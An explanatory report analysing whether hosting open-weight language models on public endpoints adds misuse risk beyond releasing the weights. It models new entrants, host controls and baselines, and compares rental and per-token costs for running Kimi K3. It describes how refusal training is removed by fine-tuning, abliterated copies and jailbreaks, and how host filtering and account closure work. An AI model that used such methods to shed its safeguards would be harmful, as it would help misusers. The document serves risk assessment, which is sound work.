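# Does serving open-weight language models through public APIs add misuse risk beyond releasing the weights?

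## What it means to serve a model that anyone can download

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers its developer obtains by training it on very large quantities of writing. These numbers encode what the model has learned, according to a 2024 background document from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives as examples Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models, and contrasts them with Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through a service. Open-weight models range from less than one billion weights to nearly three trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

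People often call such models open source, but most developers release less than the term implies. Lambert keeps the term for releases that include the training data and code, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that Llama's licence also restricts its users. The difference matters little for misuse, because someone who wants a model's answers doesn't need the training data or code, and a licence does little to stop a person who already means to break the law.

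Developers usually finish a model by training it further on chosen examples, some of which show it declining a harmful request, such as one for working malware. This refusal training changes the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned, so it comes with the download, and anyone who has the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on their own examples. The NTIA observed that fine-tuning typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than building a model from scratch. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

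Other safeguards are outside the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the model's inputs and outputs and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. These safeguards don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves.

### From a prompt to an answer

Serving a model means keeping its weights loaded on a server and answering prompts that other people's programs send over the internet. An endpoint is the address that receives the prompts, and a host is whoever runs it. Programs exchange requests and replies with the endpoint through an application programming interface (API), which sets their format.

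Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, the manual for a service that connects customers with many hosts, shows how little the customer has to do. In one example, the customer opens an account, creates a secret key and uses about a dozen lines of code to send a request to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The request contains the key, the model's name and the prompt.

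The request goes first to Hugging Face's servers, which choose a company that hosts gpt-oss-120b. Unless the customer names a host or asks for the cheapest, the servers choose the fastest, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per second. They then convert the request to the format that host uses and pass it on. The model runs on the host's machine and generates its answer token by token, and the answer is sent back to the customer's program. Hugging Face charges the customer the host's rate, with no markup.

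The customer needs no account with the host for this. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* also describes an option for customers who have an account and prefer to use the host's key. In both cases, the customer receives only text, not the weights.

### Three ways to use the same weights

A person who wants to use gpt-oss-120b, or any other open-weight model, can run it on their own machine, run it on rented graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing), or send prompts to an endpoint. The model can do much the same things in each case, but control over it differs.

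| | Own machine | Rented graphics processors | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The user | The user, on a cloud company's hardware | The host |
| Who can change them | The user | The user | The host |
| Who sees the prompts | The user alone | The user; the cloud company owns the machine but does not handle the prompts | The host, and any go-between |
| Who can cut the user off | Nobody | The cloud company can take back the hardware, but not the user's copy of the weights | The host or the go-between |

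Self-hosting here means running a model on hardware the user owns or rents, which the NTIA grouped together as computing resources under the user's control. A developer that publishes weights can no longer see what users do with them or stop those users. When a user rents hardware, the cloud company knows who pays the bill and can end the contract, but the user can still load the same weights onto another company's machines.

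Some services fall between renting hardware and using an endpoint. Continue, which makes software for programmers, distinguishes Hugging Face's shared service, where customers pay by the token, from its dedicated service, which runs an open model of the customer's choice on reserved hardware. Customers of the dedicated service pick the weights, much as self-hosters do, but they depend on a company that could turn the machine off.

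At an ordinary endpoint, the host decides which version of the model its customers get. Hosts that advertise the same model may run slightly different versions, because some quantize the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. OpenRouter, another go-between, lets customers filter hosts by precision for that reason, according to its manual, *Provider Routing*. A host can also offer to fine-tune a model on a customer's data, which lets the customer influence the weights without possessing them.

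A host can usually see the prompts, but there are exceptions. DuckDuckGo, the search company, offers two open-weight models in its chat service through a host called Tinfoil, which runs them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. DuckDuckGo says Tinfoil can't see the prompts or the answers. Companies that can see prompts don't always store them. OpenRouter passes on its customers' prompts but by default does not store them, except in some cases to meet legal duties or prevent abuse.

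### Developers, hosts, aggregators and download sites

Developers of open-weight models often serve them too, as first-party hosts. Z.ai, which Lambert lists as Zhipu, publishes the weights of its GLM models and is also one of the hosts that Hugging Face's customers can choose. A first-party host knows how it trained the model and can match its filters to the model's weaknesses, but those filters cover only traffic to its own servers.

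Any company other than the developer that runs the model for customers is a third-party host. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, and Groq serves it. Hugging Face lists eighteen hosts for text, images and other uses, including Groq, Cerebras, Together and Fireworks. A third-party host inherits whatever refusal training the developer left in the weights and has to supply every other safeguard itself, such as identity checks and filters.

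Aggregators such as OpenRouter route requests from customers to hosts. For each request, OpenRouter compares the model's hosts by the price the customer would actually pay, speed, and how often requests fail. It then picks a host at random, weighted so that the best hosts get most of the traffic. If the request fails, OpenRouter tries another host. A customer who keeps the default settings doesn't choose which company receives the prompt. Each host has its own policy on how long it keeps prompts, and some hosts train models on them, though OpenRouter lets customers exclude those hosts.

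The weights mostly come from download sites, above all Hugging Face. In September 2026, Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion. He said it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face is also an aggregator, and it hosts some models itself.

A download site has less power over misuse than a host, which can end all use of a model through its endpoint by no longer serving it. A download site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies. Developers can also bypass such sites. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so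 no single party controls the distribution, as the NTIA remarked.

Serving open-weight models has become a large business. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August 2026 for $7.5 billion, and that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter that month were open-weight. He also cites figures from Vercel, which runs a similar go-between service, showing that open-weight models' share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Endpoints for open-weight models therefore carry a great deal of traffic, but these figures don't measure how much people use the same models on their own hardware, because that use doesn't pass through a gateway.

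### How capable open-weight models are

Open-weight models now trail the best closed models, whose weights stay private, by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight model's score on 3 December 2026 and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

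A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. It has not shrunk steadily over the years. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was 130 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Public models are the better comparison for misuse by outsiders, since few outsiders can access private ones.

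The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, was at the level the closed leaders had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, and 171 for the two leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and their comparison came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did.

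The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in its own tests. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises, putting it four to seven months behind closed models. AISI's earlier internal evaluations had shown a gap of six to ten months.

Even the wider gap is short compared with the time needed to prepare for new dangers. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and governments and others were warned to act. By October, anyone could download a model that scored two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

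### The question

Much of the debate over open-weight models concerns their release. The NTIA used "marginal risk" to mean the danger that public weights add beyond closed models and other existing technology. That comparison can inform a developer who has not yet published, but it is of little use afterwards, because nobody can recall the weights. A host decides whether to serve a model after its weights are public. The weights stay public whatever the host decides, and it can reverse its decision at any time. A person might think a model's release reckless and still find that hosting it makes nothing worse, or approve of the release and object to how a particular company serves the model. The question here is whether offering an open-weight model through a public endpoint leads to more harm from misuse than if people could only download the weights and run them themselves.

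## The argument that hosting adds nothing, and where it can fail

The case for answering no is short. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can already have it, without its refusals and with nobody reading the prompts. A company that puts the same model behind an endpoint therefore gives that person nothing new. In steps:

1. Anyone who would misuse the model through an endpoint can download the weights instead.
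2. The downloaded copy is at least as dangerous as the endpoint, because its user can remove the refusals and nobody watches what the user does.
3. The endpoint therefore adds no misuse risk. It may even reduce the risk, if some people use it who would otherwise have run their own copy, and the host stops them.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from points that are common in writing about open-weight models. No host or researcher seems to have published it in full.

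Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, comes closest to making this argument. It published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026 and gave its reasons in a post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, tested them on dangerous tasks in fields such as biology and hacking, and found them comparable to other open-weight models. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, partly because "models of comparable or greater strength in these domains are already downloadable". In the same post, the company rates hosted fine-tuning as less risky than publishing weights, because a provider can monitor its customers, keep guardrails in place and revoke access.

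Someone who accepts both points has accepted most of the argument that hosting adds nothing. But Thinking Machines was defending the release of weights and treated hosting as a stage before release. It made no claim about hosting a model whose weights are already public.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise that a download is at least as dangerous as hosted access has the better support. Users who download a model can remove its refusals unobserved, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that they can also fine-tune it to add harmful abilities. They don't each have to remove the refusals themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already carries thousands of abliterated models, copies altered so that they no longer refuse, and that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared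 since its release.

Brammer (2023) similarly concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access to a model. The paper, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. An API that only answers queries is two levels above fully closed, and unrestricted download is one level below fully open. The ranking draws on interviews, a survey and working-group discussions, so it is evidence of what informed people thought in 2023 and doesn't measure harm.

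The download isn't always much more dangerous than the API. In its response to an NTIA request for comments, Hugging Face (2024) named three conditions that must hold before open weights carry more risk than an API. The misuse must need fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer, the malicious content must be easy for software to recognise, and the API's safeguards must withstand basic tricks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A swindler who wants a polite email about an unpaid invoice needs no fine-tuning, and nothing in the text would alert a filter, so the API and the download serve this person equally well. This is consistent with the premise that the download is at least as dangerous as the API, but it gives less reason to expect that a host will stop the swindler.

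A bigger problem with the premise about downloading is that someone who can download a model may not be able to use it. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility. Public weights may be useless to someone who lacks the hardware, the skill or a usable interface, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach huge numbers of people, some of them dangerous. Solaiman's example is the man who used ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025.

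Hugging Face drew the same distinction in its comments to the NTIA. The comments supplied the main objection to the argument that hosting adds nothing, even though the company hosts models and might be expected to argue that hosting is harmless. It wrote that weights may be available without being accessible to people who lack the computers or skills to run them, and that a managed API greatly increases the scale of availability. It added that APIs can broaden availability "even to malicious actors".

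Even if every potential misuser could download the weights and, with enough effort, run them, it doesn't follow that hosting adds no misuse risk. Some people wouldn't bother, or would try and give up. If those people would send prompts to an endpoint, their misuse happens only because the endpoint exists. Judging the added risk therefore requires knowing how many potential misusers would actually run the weights themselves if no endpoint were available.

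### What to compare an endpoint with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a method for comparisons of this kind. They measured marginal risk against closed models and older technology, as the NTIA later did, but allowed other relevant reference points too. Their framework takes one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
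2. Establish how much of the harm would exist without open models.
3. Establish what already defends against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete.

The framework was designed for judging the release of weights, but it also allows hypothetical baselines, so it can be applied to hosting. The baseline for hosting is a world in which the weights are public, people run them on their own or rented machines, closed services operate as usual, and no public endpoint serves the model. Using a world in which the weights had stayed private as the baseline would attribute to the host harm that the developer's release made possible. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available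 Model Weights* (2024) applied similar reasoning to new releases. When deciding whether to restrict future weights, the agency considered what danger they would add to that of the weights already in circulation. In the comparison for hosting, the model stays the same and only the way people access it changes.

An endpoint adds only the harm that its users would not have managed otherwise, so the baseline should include closed services. If nobody hosts a particular open-weight model, a person who wants help with a scam and whose laptop is too old to run the model may still get that help from a closed chatbot or an endpoint for an older model.

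Assessing each kind of misuse separately also matters for hosting. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a great deal to the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. The judgment on software flaws predates the hacking abilities of the 2026 models. Releasing the weights of image generators did a lot of damage, but hosting them may have added little, because many could run on a phone or laptop and most people who wanted one could already run it. With a very large language model, hosting could add more risk than releasing the weights, because few people can run the model themselves.

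Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh added risk against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A test of hosting built on it has the same limits.

### A test for when hosting adds harm

Let L be the number of people who would misuse the model by self-hosting if no endpoint existed. When an endpoint opens, a share m of them switch to it. It also draws E new entrants, who misuse the model through the endpoint but would not have run the weights themselves. Host controls stop a share s of the harm that people attempt through the endpoint. For now, suppose that each person attempts one unit of harm.

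Without the endpoint, total harm is L. With it, the people who stay on their own machines do L(1 − m). The entrants and switchers together attempt E + mL through the endpoint, and a share 1 − s of that gets past the host. The change in harm is therefore

L(1 − m) + (1 − s)(E + mL) − L = E(1 − s) − mLs

The term E(1 − s) is the harm that new entrants do despite the host. The term mLs is the harm that switchers would have done on their own machines but that the host prevents.

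The argument that hosting adds nothing is the case E = 0. The change is then −mLs, which is either zero or a reduction, just as the argument concludes. Once there are new entrants, hosting breaks even when

s = E / (E + mL)

The right-hand side is the new entrants' share of all misuse attempted through the endpoint. If that share is half, the host has to stop half of all the attempted misuse to leave the world no worse off than before.

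The table shows an example with the invented values L = 100, m = 0.4 and E = 60.

| Invented case | Harm from new entrants | Harm prevented among switchers | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host stops 30% | 42 | 12 | +30 |
| Host stops 60% | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Host stops 80% | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Host stops 80%, and half of the blocked switchers return to their own copy | 12 | 16 | −4 |

With the same customers, the same endpoint raises total harm by 30% under weak controls and lowers it by 20% under strong ones. So neither "hosting adds risk" nor "hosting adds nothing" can be true of open-weight models in general, unless E is close to zero everywhere.

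The bottom row shows how open weights make closing accounts less effective. A new entrant whose account the host closes may have no alternative, but a switcher still has the weights. If a share r of the blocked switchers return to their own copies, the host prevents only mLs(1 − r), and the break-even point rises to E / (E + mL(1 − r)). In the example, that is 75% instead of 60%. If all of them return, hosting can't reduce harm, and every entrant who gets past the controls adds to it.

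Some misusers who would otherwise have switched from self-hosting will expect the controls and stay away. Suppose that a host strict enough to stop 80% of harm attracts only 10% of self-hosting misusers, where a lax one would attract 40%. The endpoint then adds 12 units of harm and prevents 8, for a net increase of 4, whereas the table showed a net reduction of 20. Strict controls should also deter some new entrants, so the net effect could be an increase or a decrease. Either way, harm by people who avoid the host and run the model themselves shouldn't be counted as prevented.

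#### When people do more or less than one unit of harm

Dropping the assumption that everyone does the same amount of harm exposes a way for the argument to fail without a single new entrant. An endpoint may be faster than the hardware a switcher could afford, or handle many requests at once. If switchers attempt k times as much harm through the endpoint as they would have on their own machines, then with E = 0 the change is

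mL[k(1 − s) − 1]

With k = 2 and a host that stops 30% of attempted harm, harm rises by 16 units in the example. The host would have to stop half to cancel the extra speed. Hugging Face made a related point when it told the NTIA that even controlled risks can outweigh those of open models through the scale of deployment.

Differences in how much harm each person does can also favour the host, because new entrants may be less capable than people who run their own models and may each do less damage. If the 60 entrants each attempt a tenth as much harm as a self-hoster, they count as 6 self-hosters, and the break-even point drops from 60% to 13%. The number of accounts closed or people caught is therefore weak evidence of whether an endpoint does net harm. Judging that also requires knowing how much damage those people would have done and whether they could have done it without the endpoint.

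### Who the new entrants would be

The size of E depends on who cannot or will not run the weights, which varies with the size of the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential users of a frontier open-weight model into four tiers in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

- Ordinary users don't modify weights. They rely on existing software for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways around safeguards.
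- Skilled developers have the computing power of a single server and can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, optimise the system that runs it and build agents, programs in which the model carries out tasks by itself.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops such models.

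Tse and colleagues emphasize how the tiers interact more than any single tier. An ordinary user doesn't have to know how to remove refusals, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. For a small model, that supports the argument that hosting adds nothing, because the ordinary user can download the altered copy and run it on a home computer without an endpoint.

For the largest models, the altered copy is just as easy to find, but an ordinary user has nothing to run it on, and a skilled developer with one server may struggle. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This makes release less worrying, but only if people have to serve the model themselves. An API endpoint serves it for anyone with an account.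 The need for computing power and expertise then limits only fine-tuning, and most of the potential new users come from the two lower tiers, which could not serve the model themselves.

Professional teams and well-resourced actors are more likely to be among the L than the E. They can run their own copies, and those planning something serious have good reason to avoid a company that might keep their prompts. If so, m is lowest for the people a host would most like to catch, and any misuse that hosting prevents would come mainly from less dangerous switchers.

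*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reaches a similar division through a mathematical model of whether a laboratory should publish or withhold weights. A group denied the weights finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, so the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the weights are worth q to the group, immediate release adds q·e^(−λt) to its expected capability after t years. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so after one year release adds about 39% of q, and substitutes would have provided the rest. The rate for opportunistic adversaries is close to zero, so release adds almost all of q.

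Commey doesn't model the hosting of weights that are already public, but the reasoning still applies if the substitute for an endpoint is running one's own copy of the model. A professional team will have a working copy soon after the weights are released, so an endpoint adds almost nothing to what it can do, but an opportunist may never have one. Commey also allows for a delay between the release of weights and a group's effective use of them, and mentions Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a release that needs a lot of computing power. A group can't run such a model itself until it has the hardware, but an endpoint cuts the delay to the few minutes it takes to open an account.

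The rates in Commey's model are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for hosting. The model is still useful in practice because it shows the need to count the users whom public access newly enables, which for an endpoint is E. The cost of running large language models and the kinds of people who appear in records of actual misuse give some idea of E's size.

### One more host among many

Plenty of companies already serve gpt-oss-120b, so if another company decides not to, the people who would have misused its endpoint will mostly use someone else's. If it serves the model and later stops, an aggregator such as OpenRouter can route its customers to another host, possibly without their noticing. The company can therefore truthfully say that its own endpoint brings in almost no new entrants.

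Every other host can make the same argument. Suppose that ten hosts serve the model in the invented example, each stops 30% of harm, and any one of them would be enough to bring in all 60 entrants. If one host withdraws, the 60 use the other nine and total harm stays the same. If all ten withdraw, total harm falls by 30 units, so hosting as a whole adds harm even though each host's separate contribution is zero.

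Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. A single company deciding whether to host a model needs the baseline in which the other hosts continue to serve it. A government writing rules for all hosts, or an industry group trying to agree on which models not to serve, needs the baseline in which no host serves the model. The argument fails when a host uses the single-company figure to oppose a rule that would bind every host.

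The NTIA saw the same problem with releasing weights. It used marginal risk as its standard, but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Thinking Machines' reasoning about Inkling is open to that objection, because the company compared its models with open-weight models already available, and each of those models' developers could have made the same comparison with the others. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Something similar may happen among hosts if competition steadily lowers the price of access and keeps adding entrants that no single host brought in.

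An additional host can also increase harm if it is laxer than the rest. Suppose every existing host stops 80% of harm and a new one stops only 30%. If all 100 endpoint misusers in the example move to the new host, the harm they do rises from 20 units to 70. Hosting as a whole then goes from preventing 20 units of harm to adding 30, even though the new host has attracted no one who wasn't already misusing an endpoint.

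The effect is weaker in the other direction. A strict host that joins a market of lax ones can stop only the misusers who choose it, and they can switch to another. When customers can compare hosts easily, the effective s for hosting as a whole is probably closer to that of the laxest convenient host than to the average. This favours common rules over voluntary strictness, though a rule that some hosts escape would have the same weakness.

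### Endpoints that open before the weights

The argument that hosting adds nothing does not apply before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can download them yet. Some developers open an endpoint first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them that day, eleven days after the launch.

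Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access and offered an API. Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines made Inkling's weights and hosted fine-tuning available at launch. The company also previewed Inkling-Small but withheld that model's weights for further testing.

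Whether an early endpoint adds harm depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The invented example can be extended to show this, with a host that stops 80% of misuse. If neither the endpoint nor the weights are available, nobody misuses the model and harm is zero. If only the endpoint is available, the 60 entrants and the 40 self-hosters willing to use an endpoint do 20 units of harm over the period the figures cover, or 32 if the other 60 self-hosters also use it because they have no alternative. Harm is 80 units when both the endpoint and the weights are available, and 100 when only the weights are. An early endpoint therefore adds harm compared with waiting, but prevents a good deal compared with publishing the weights on the first day.

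On the second comparison, Thinking Machines recommends giving the public monitored access before releasing the weights, so that the developer can see how people misuse the model and others can prepare. At that stage the developer can still change the safeguards, withdraw the model, or decide not to publish the weights if it finds something alarming. Nobody has a copy to fall back on, so r in the formula is zero, the best case for a host of an open-weight model. The benefit depends on the developer's willingness to act on what it sees. A published deadline, such as Moonshot's, makes that harder, and eleven days is little time to notice a pattern of misuse, let alone help anyone defend against it.

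Only the developer, or a company it has given the weights to, can open an endpoint before the weights are public. Other hosts have to wait for the release, but they already have the hardware and staff, so they may be serving a large model within hours, while many of the people who could eventually run it themselves are still looking for a machine.

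## Cost, hardware and skill: what an endpoint removes

The number of new entrants an endpoint attracts depends on how much money and trouble it saves them. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it takes hardware, electricity and some skill. The smallest models run on a laptop, while the largest need a server that few people could afford to buy and that costs tens of dollars an hour to rent.

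### Available and accessible

Weights that are available to everyone may still not be accessible to a particular person. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, divide accessibility into three parts:

- Resourcing is the hardware and money it takes to store, run and adapt the model.
- Technical usability is how easily a person can operate it. Interfaces, APIs, ready-made software and the person's own skill all count.
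- Utility is what the person can get out of it, which depends on the languages it handles, whether it accepts images, how much text it can take in at once and how well its developer has documented it.

An endpoint mainly changes the resources a user needs and how easy the model is to use. The host pays for the processors and maintains the software, and the customer pays for each token. The model is about as useful either way because the weights are the same, though someone who has to compress it to run on a smaller machine may end up with a worse version.

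Solaiman and colleagues expect these barriers to prevent some misuse. High costs can discourage malicious users, and a layperson can't carry out a sophisticated attack without learning more first. They also expect easy interfaces to help malicious people with little computer literacy, whether the model is open or closed. They judge whether each factor raises or lowers misuse, but don't estimate how many people any of them stops.

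In its 2024 submission to the NTIA, Hugging Face wrote that, for uses that need no customisation, a managed API greatly widens availability "independently of whether model weights are directly accessible". The API therefore still widens availability when the weights are public. An API user needs only an internet connection and perhaps an account. Hugging Face also wrote that how quickly an AI system spreads depends on whether the weights are public, how costly and difficult the model is to run, whether someone offers it as a product or API, and how widely people have heard of it. It did not quantify any of these factors.

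### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how large the difference can be. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced the model on 16 July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, behind only the strongest closed models in overall performance. Moonshot made it available through its endpoint that day and released the weights on 27 July.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its weights are divided into 896 groups called experts. It uses only 16 experts for each token, so it uses about 104 billion weights at a time. This greatly reduces computation but saves very little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them loaded.

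The memory needed follows from the number of weights. K3 stores most of them in four bits each, and a byte is eight bits:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The real download is somewhat larger, partly because it includes scaling factors shared by blocks of weights. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, gives a measured size of 1,560.94 gigabytes in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues put the total at around 20% more than the model's size, or about 1.87 terabytes for K3.

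No single processor has nearly that much memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 2,304 and can hold K3. Eight of the slightly older B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, have 1,536, about 25 gigabytes too few for the weights alone. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used free program for running language models, also gives the minimum as either one server with eight B300s, where K3 barely fits, or 16 B200s.

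Hyperstack ran K3 on H100s, an older generation of GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. About twenty could in theory hold the weights, but K3's internal structure divides evenly only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 GPUs. Sixteen are too few, so Hyperstack used 32, spread over four machines.

A company serving many customers needs more hardware. GMI Cloud, which sells computing for AI, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for production use. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, priced 64 processors at more than 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) and estimated that they would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's electricity supply can provide. Someone running K3 only for their own use could manage with the single eight-processor server.

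Running one of the largest open-weight models still takes roughly one very expensive machine, because processors have gained memory about as fast as the models have grown. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3, then one of the best open-weight models, also needed eight processors. These were H200s, which together cost about $256,000, not counting the rest of the server.

### Renting a machine or paying by the token

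Most people who wanted to run K3 themselves would rent processors, and prices vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per processor-hour and the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November. Those are implied index prices, and customers may find cheaper offers. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which collects rates from more than 35 cloud companies, has shown a lowest B300 price of $3.51. The lowest rates may be for spare capacity that the owner can take back at any time, and a customer who needs eight linked processors may not find them at that price. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a mid-October index of actual transactions of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53.

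The alternative is to pay an endpoint by the token. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 in July 2026, which 快刀青衣 put at about a third of the price of closed models of similar ability. That is expensive for an open-weight model. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues recorded output prices per million tokens of $1.10 for DeepSeek v3 and $16 for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with $30 for GPT-4 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices for other models don't affect the break-even for K3, but they limit what a misuser has to pay for help that an older or weaker model could also give.

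Renting becomes cheaper than the endpoint when the user generates more tokens per hour than the rent would have bought:

break-even output, in millions of tokens per hour = hourly rent ÷ price per million tokens

Renting eight B300s at the index price costs 8 × $10.85 = $86.80 an hour. Dividing by $15 per million tokens gives 5.8 million tokens an hour, or about 1,600 a second. The table repeats the calculation for other machines and prices.

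| Machine and source of the rental price | Price per processor-hour | Rent per hour | Break-even output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, lowest price on GPUTable | $3.51 | $28 | 1.9 million tokens |
| 32 H100s, Hyperstack's July price for interruptible capacity | $2.00 | $64 | 4.3 million tokens |
| 8 B300s, EconoTimes index | $10.85 | $87 | 5.8 million tokens |
| 32 H100s, EconoTimes transaction index | $2.74 | $88 | 5.8 million tokens |
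| 16 B200s, EconoTimes index | $9.52 | $152 | 10.2 million tokens |
| 64 B300s, EconoTimes index | $10.85 | $694 | 46.3 million tokens |

One person can't easily produce that much. vLLM's team measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, a close relative of the B300. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, raised this to 370. Hyperstack quotes vLLM's best figure for eight GB300s as 331 tokens a second. At that speed, someone who ran the model continuously would get 1.2 million tokens an hour. Moonshot's endpoint would have charged about $18 for that many tokens, while renting the eight GB300s for the hour would cost $34 even at GPUTable's lowest price.

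A host can do better because it has many customers. For each token, a processor has to read the active weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If several requests are waiting, the processor can read shared weights once and use them for every request. On Hyperstack's 32 H100s, one request produced 5.8 tokens a second, while four together produced 14. CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured 198,000 tokens a minute for each GB300 with 32 requests running at once. At that rate, eight GB300s would process about 95 million tokens an hour. Even if only a tenth of those were output tokens, the machine would be well past break-even.

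The formula leaves out some costs on both sides. Endpoints also charge for input tokens, which matters for agents because they may read long files and reread their own earlier work at each step. If the output price is p, the input price is q, and the model reads a tokens for each one it writes, the break-even becomes rent ÷ (p + aq). With an invented input price of $3 and ten tokens read for each one written, the break-even for eight B300s falls from 5.8 million to 1.9 million output tokens an hour. The self-hoster also pays while the machine is loading or idle, and someone has to look after it.

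#### Who saves the most

The endpoint helps the occasional user most. Someone who wants a million output tokens from K3 over a month pays Moonshot $15, plus the cost of input. Renting eight B300s for the month at the index price costs about $63,000, the endpoint's price for 4.2 billion output tokens.

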